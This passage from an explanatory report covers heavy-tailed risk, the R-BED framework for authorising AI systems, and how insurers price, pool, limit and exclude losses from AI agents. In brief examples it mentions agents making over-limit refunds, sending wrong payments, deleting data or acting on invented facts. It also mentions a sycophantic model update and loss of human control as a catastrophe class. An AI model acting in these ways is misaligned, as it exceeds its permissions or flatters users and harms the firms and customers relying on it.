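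The simplest worst-case rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires a list of possible outcomes but no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody can estimate them. But it gives a 10^(−20) chance of disaster the same weight as a 10% chance, so anyone can block a project by imagining a terrible outcome. If every option has a terrible outcome, the rule offers no guidance. Weitzman raises this problem when he asks how to compare the tail of climate change with the tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

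**The ruin argument.** Taleb and his co-authors distinguish losses that people can recover from and ruin, which is permanent. If each year carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, however small p is. Suppose that each year an investment has a 99% chance of growing by 10% and a 1% chance of losing everything. Its expected value rises by 8.9% a year, but its chance of surviving 500 years is below 1%. No average return makes up for that, because an investor who has lost everything has nothing left to reinvest.

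The argument requires a definition of ruin and a reason to expect continued exposure, but it doesn't require an expected loss. It is persuasive for a repeated risk that could destroy the whole system. It leads to bad advice when the risk shrinks over time. If p starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever being ruined stays below 2%. It also doesn't help in choosing between two options that both risk ruin. Bankruptcy is ruin for one firm's owners, but an economy of many firms routinely survives it.

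Deciding which risks could destroy the whole system still takes judgement. Taleb and several co-authors used the ruin argument in 2014 to call for severe limits on genetically modified crops. Weitzman had judged the same crops far less dangerous than climate change, because countless mutations have already gone through natural selection without producing plants that overrun everything else.

### Expected, stressed and tail loss in R-BED

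*R-BED* (Srivastava, preprint, November 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. The method keeps three kinds of loss separate rather than relying on one number.

*Expected loss* is the average. For harm that begins with a technical failure, it is

P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × E[severity, given harm]

*Stressed loss* is the loss in a written scenario that is severe but plausible. Evaluators list the scenario's assumptions but don't have to give it a probability. The scenario might be a fault in a component that many systems share, or a burst of failures that overwhelms the people meant to respond.

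*Tail loss* means a figure such as VaR or expected shortfall. Srivastava allows such a figure only if a defensible loss distribution supports it, a condition that would currently rule out most tail figures for losses from AI agents.

Every system with authority to act at scale and every severe or irreversible harm needs at least one stress scenario. The claim that the organisation could withstand the loss counts as unresolved until it has been assessed, and a favourable expected loss can't substitute for an assessment. The rules forbid full deployment while any claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

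An invented comparison in the paper shows why the separation matters. Adding an independent limit check to an agent cuts its expected loss by more than 98%, from 1.92 to 0.028 units per session. The average severity of the remaining harms rises from 60 to 70, because the failures that still get through are larger. Someone who saw only the drop in expected loss might wrongly assume that the worst case had improved too.

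The method also requires evaluators to set the acceptable failure rate before testing. In another hypothetical example, the limit is 10%, and an agent that issues refunds completes no over-limit refund in 25 forced attempts. The agent does not pass, because the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 13.7%. After engineers add a separate check, it completes none in 60 attempts, which lowers the bound to 6%. The agent still gets only a restricted pilot, because no evidence from realistic use yet shows that it obeys the ban on unauthorised refunds.

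Srivastava states that nobody has validated the framework empirically, and the examples are synthetic. The framework also leaves the hardest choice, how severe the stress scenario should be, to judgement. When the expected loss is infinite, the decision has to rest on that scenario, but "severe but plausible" could mean a loss of $1 million to one evaluator and $1 billion to another. Sixty trials without a failure put an upper bound on the agent's likely failure rate, but they don't show which of those losses is more realistic.

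## Insuring AI agents when losses may be heavy-tailed

A firm that deploys an AI agent despite the chance of a ruinous loss can pay an insurer to cover part of that loss. To set a price, the insurer needs to know its own expected payout, not the total expected loss. Policies normally cap the payout, so insurers can cover a risk even when the expected loss is infinite, but someone else then bears most of any very large loss.

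### What a policy limit does

Suppose a policy pays each loss in full up to $1 million. In the running example with α = 0.8, the insurer expects to pay about $86,000 per loss. After 1,000 independent losses, the standard error of the average payout is about 7%, so the insurer can soon tell whether its price is roughly right. With a limit of $10 billion, it would need about a million losses for the same precision.

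If we cap losses at $10 billion, the expected loss is about $752,000, of which the insurer bears $86,000, or roughly 11%. The firm bears the other $666,000 until it runs out of money, and then the losses fall on its customers and anyone else it has harmed. Since the premium reflects only the insurer's share, a low premium is not evidence that an agent is safe.

Large companies often buy insurance in layers, which together form a "coverage tower". Trout and colleagues think towers for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030. The table shows the expected payout per loss for each layer of such a tower.

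| Part of each loss | α = 0.8 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 million | $86,000 | $40,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | $73,000 | $7,300 |
| $10 million to $100 million | $116,000 | $4,600 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $185,000 | $2,900 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $292,000 | $1,800 |

An insurer that assumes α = 1.2 when the true value is 0.8 charges about half of what it should for the bottom layer and less than 1% of what it should for the top layer. Because α is unknown for AI agents, insurers have good reason to start with low limits.

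### Why pooling can fail

Insurers normally reduce their risk by holding many small shares of independent risks instead of one large one. Chen and colleagues show that this makes matters worse when the losses are Pareto with an infinite mean. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent Pareto losses with the same minimum and the same α of 1 or less, and let θ₁, …, θₙ be positive shares that add up to 1. Then for every x above the minimum loss,

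P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x)

The insurer's losses are more likely to exceed any given amount if it holds the pool than if it holds the whole of a single risk. The pool's value at risk (VaR) is therefore higher at every confidence level.

With two risks and α = 1, we can check this exactly. If we measure losses in multiples of the minimum, the chance that the average of the two exceeds x is

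1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²)

The first term is the chance that a single loss exceeds x, and the second is positive whenever x is above 1.

An insurer that holds half of each of two risks, instead of all of one, suffers a given amount of damage only if one loss is about twice as large. At α = 0.8, a loss twice as large is 1.74 times rarer, but either risk could produce it, so the chance of that damage rises by about 15%. In the running example, the chance of losing more than $1 million rises from 2.5% with one risk to 3.0% with half of each. At α = 1.2, a loss twice as large is 2.3 times rarer, and pooling lowers the chance from 0.40% to 0.36%.

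The result requires all the losses to have the same distribution, with a tail at least as heavy as a Pareto with α = 1. It covers losses that are independent or negatively related, meaning that learning one loss was small never makes it more likely that the others were small too. If only the upper part of the distribution is Pareto, a similar result holds there, as long as the ordinary losses aren't too small. Chen and colleagues found no natural model of positive dependence that gives the same result, apart from mixing independent losses with perfectly matched ones. Firms whose agents use the same model probably have positively related losses, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

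The result also can't hold at every x once the mean is finite, and a policy limit makes the mean finite. Chen and colleagues prove a weaker version for capped losses. If an insurer holds equal shares of n policies with the same limit, pooling still raises the chance that the average loss exceeds any given amount up to the limit divided by n. For two policies with limits of $1 million, that range extends to $500,000. For 100 such policies it extends only to $10,000, which is the minimum loss in the running example, so the theorem no longer rules out a benefit from pooling. If the 100 policies had limits of $1 billion, the theorem would still apply up to $10 million.

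An insurer with many independent policies and low limits can diversify even if the underlying losses have an infinite mean. Trout and colleagues' warning that diversification "breaks down entirely" if tails are heavy enough is fair for very high limits.

### Common shocks and shared suppliers

Low limits don't help nearly as much when the policies are not independent. A shared fault can cause a modest loss at every insured firm at once, and adding more firms doesn't average it out. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives a formula for this. Suppose a common shock occurs with probability q and changes the expected payout per policy from m to s. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average payout approaches

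q(1 − q)(s − m)²

Suppose a shock has a 1% chance of occurring in a given year and raises the expected payout per policy from $20,000 to $500,000. The overall expected payout per policy is then $24,800, but the standard deviation of the average payout never falls below about $48,000, however many policies the insurer sells, even though every payout is finite. The formula treats the severity of the shock as fixed, so the variance would be higher if severity varied.

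If one shock triggers every policy, the insurer could lose the per-policy limit multiplied by the number of policies. With 10,000 policies and a $1 million limit on each, that is $10 billion, so the insurer also needs a limit on its total payout for one event, reinsurance, or an exclusion for the shared cause.

Trout and colleagues identify Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three dominant model suppliers. Three cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, supply about 60% of the computing that agents run on. If the insurer in the example spread its policies equally across three suppliers with independent faults, the minimum standard deviation would fall only from $48,000 to about $28,000.

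A supplier can also cause problems without a technical failure. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, but reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Court rulings are another shared cause, since one decision can create a new liability for a whole class of policyholders. Trout and colleagues partly blame unexpected changes in legal doctrine for the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s.

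They also give reasons to think the danger is lower than the market shares suggest. Each supplier runs several families of models with different weaknesses, most developers keep a backup with another supplier, and companies fix vulnerabilities quickly. As of July 2026, no shared weakness of this kind had caused a major loss. A backup supplier helps during an outage, but it can't undo the harm if an agent has already paid the wrong people or deleted data.

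### Pricing from a record of the agent's actions

An insurer could also try to measure each agent's risk directly. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes pricing each task using information about the customer and the task's trace, the log of everything the agent did. The customer matters because the same commands might be harmless in a test environment but cause very large losses at a bank.

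The method has three steps.

1. Software sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment.
2. It scores each action for irreversibility, how much the action affects, uncertainty, timing, and how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The score for the whole trace combines the average action with the worst ones.
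3. Fixed rules turn that score into a probability of loss and combine it with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy.

The expected claim is then

p · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a loss, v is a discount for losses that are hard to attribute to the agent, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. S is the severity, D the deductible and C the policy limit. The premium also includes a charge for the tail, based on CVaR (another name for expected shortfall).

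In a worked example, an agent repairs code and then changes a live database, with $29,200 at stake. Most of its ten actions are harmless, but the database change raises the estimated probability of failure from 6% to 23%. The resulting premium is $12,324, or 42% of the amount at stake. Few customers would pay that for a single task, so having someone check the change before the agent makes it is more sensible.

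The main test on real traces used 1,000 runs of coding agents. The system intervened whenever the expected saving in claims exceeded the cost of a review or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). This cut the 95% CVaR by 72%, to $3,069, with interventions in 18.8% of runs. Stopping every action of a dangerous type reduced the CVaR only to $5,018 and required interventions in 25.7% of runs. More accurate premiums without intervention didn't reduce the CVaR, because they only change who pays.

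The researchers assigned every dollar loss by rule, using public incidents as a guide to scale, rather than taking losses from insurance claims. The same rules determine when to intervene and how much each intervention saves, so the 72% is partly circular. In an audit of 300 traces, a second expert accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. The paper treats this as support for the labelling rules but not for the size of the losses.

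The test also measures heavy tails poorly. The 95% CVaR averages the worst 50 of the 1,000 runs, and each run's amount is an expected claim, which already averages a rare disaster with the far more common outcome of no loss. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 billion loss would appear in the data as a $1,000 loss, before any policy limit.

In a separate test with 25,000 simulated tasks, the method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The simulation generated its traces from the same failure probabilities that the method then had to estimate. Real traces contain a weaker signal. On 5,000 coding runs, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time (an AUC of 0.637), compared with 50% for guessing.

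Better risk scores didn't make the simulated insurer solvent either. Solvency here means that one period's premiums cover claims and administration without outside capital. Adding the full CVaR to premiums raised the solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. The paper also restricts the method to agents with a defined role and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent doesn't build up a history of comparable tasks.

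Trout and colleagues also want insurers to test agents directly while claims data are scarce. They suggest estimating the probability of failure from tests under normal conditions and the upper end of severity from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. Red teaming can underestimate that upper end, because there may be worse failures than the ones the testers managed to cause. Restricting what the agent can access sets a much firmer upper limit on severity.

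### Catastrophes above $50 billion

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, such as a CrowdStrike-scale failure at a major supplier. They expect virtually no private cover for larger catastrophes, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism or the loss of human control over an AI system. They suggest several ways to cover losses too large for ordinary insurance.

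A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, in this case the companies that build frontier models. US nuclear power companies have one, which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident. Trout and colleagues expect a mutual to pay for safety research and pressure careless members.

Spreading risk through a mutual has the problem that Chen and colleagues describe. In their market model, companies with infinite-mean losses keep their own or swap them whole instead of splitting them. Payout limits would help a mutual less than an ordinary insurer because it would have so few companies to pool. With five members and a limit of $10 billion each, the theorem for capped losses still applies to average losses up to $2 billion. A mutual of AI companies might still be worthwhile, but more for inspections and safety research than for diversification.

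**Catastrophe bonds** pass the risk to investors, who lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Chen and colleagues find that both sides can gain when companies transfer infinite-mean losses to outsiders who have no such losses and tolerate risk better, which favours these bonds. But investors must put up the full amount in advance, which makes the cover expensive, and such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Investors would also have to judge a risk that the AI companies understand much better than they do.

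**A public backstop** makes the government responsible for losses above a set level. For American nuclear accidents, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for losses beyond that. Trout and colleagues want governments to require something in return, such as premiums or security measures. They contrast the nuclear scheme, which has earned the government modest net revenue, with the American backstop for terrorism insurance, which they describe as a straight subsidy. Some evidence suggests that the subsidy has encouraged carelessness.

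A fair price for a backstop depends heavily on α. Suppose losses above $1 billion follow a power law and no loss can exceed $5 trillion. If the government pays the part of each loss above $50 billion, it bears about 34% of the expected cost above $1 billion at α = 1.2. At α = 0.74, the value that Henderson and colleagues fitted to the number of victims in cyber events, it bears about 78%. Taxpayers could therefore bear most of the expected cost even though private insurers might appear to carry most of the risk, because they would pay for nearly all of the events.

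Trout and colleagues argue for settling these arrangements before a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans, which grounded flights and halted major construction projects until the government intervened.

### Exclusions and new cover in 2026

Many existing policies cover AI losses without mentioning them. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate from March 2026 that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" in this way, mostly in policies for cyber incidents, professional errors and general liability. Insurers had not priced the risk and often didn't know how much of it they had.

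Many insurers are now excluding AI risks. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in the United States in January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. In August, Reuters reported that cyber insurers were also adapting their policies to rogue AI agents.

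A few insurers and specialist underwriters sell affirmative cover, which explicitly includes AI losses. Some add it to an existing policy, often with a sublimit, a lower maximum that applies only to AI losses. Others sell separate policies for problems such as invented answers, data leaks and copyright claims, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe these products as expensive, hard to get and often narrow, and estimate that the largest companies will need limits 10 to 100 times higher. Even a $50 million limit is hard to price if α is 0.8, because the average payout after 1,000 independent losses would have a standard error of about 29%.

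Trout and colleagues recommend controlling common shocks by excluding losses that begin with a failure at the model supplier. This protects the insurer but leaves its customers uninsured against failures they can't control. The exclusion may also be hard to enforce. If an agent invents a fact and acts on it, the fault might lie with the underlying model, the customer's instructions or the data the agent retrieved, and nobody can tell which without detailed logs.

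The insurer's payout also depends on how the policy defines a single loss. Suppose an agent sends 5,000 wrong payments of $2,000 each under a policy with a $1 million limit per loss. If the policy treats them as one loss, the insurer pays $1 million. If it treats them as 5,000 losses, the insurer pays the full $10 million, unless each has a deductible. Courts have disagreed about such questions for decades. After the attack on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars depended on whether it counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies state which errors count as one loss.

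Some people doubt that the danger justifies these changes. The Financial Times has reported the view that the warnings are overblown and help to sell new products. Insurers have something to gain, since a company that loses its AI cover may pay extra to get it back. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects this "repurchase demand". Trout and colleagues argue for urgent action, but even they think the risk of many simultaneous AI losses is currently low or can be managed through exclusions.

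The low limits on the new policies don't show whether losses from AI agents are heavy-tailed, because an insurer would set a low limit if it feared a heavy tail or if it simply had no data. A few profitable years wouldn't resolve the question either, because they would give very little evidence about losses too rare to have happened yet.

Claims on the new policies could eventually provide the dollar amounts that public incident databases lack, but only if insurers record the full loss and not just what they paid. Under a $1 million limit, a $2 million loss and a $2 billion loss lead to the same payment. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that includes the estimated loss from each incident. Those estimates could be used to measure α only if they included the part of each loss above the policy limit.
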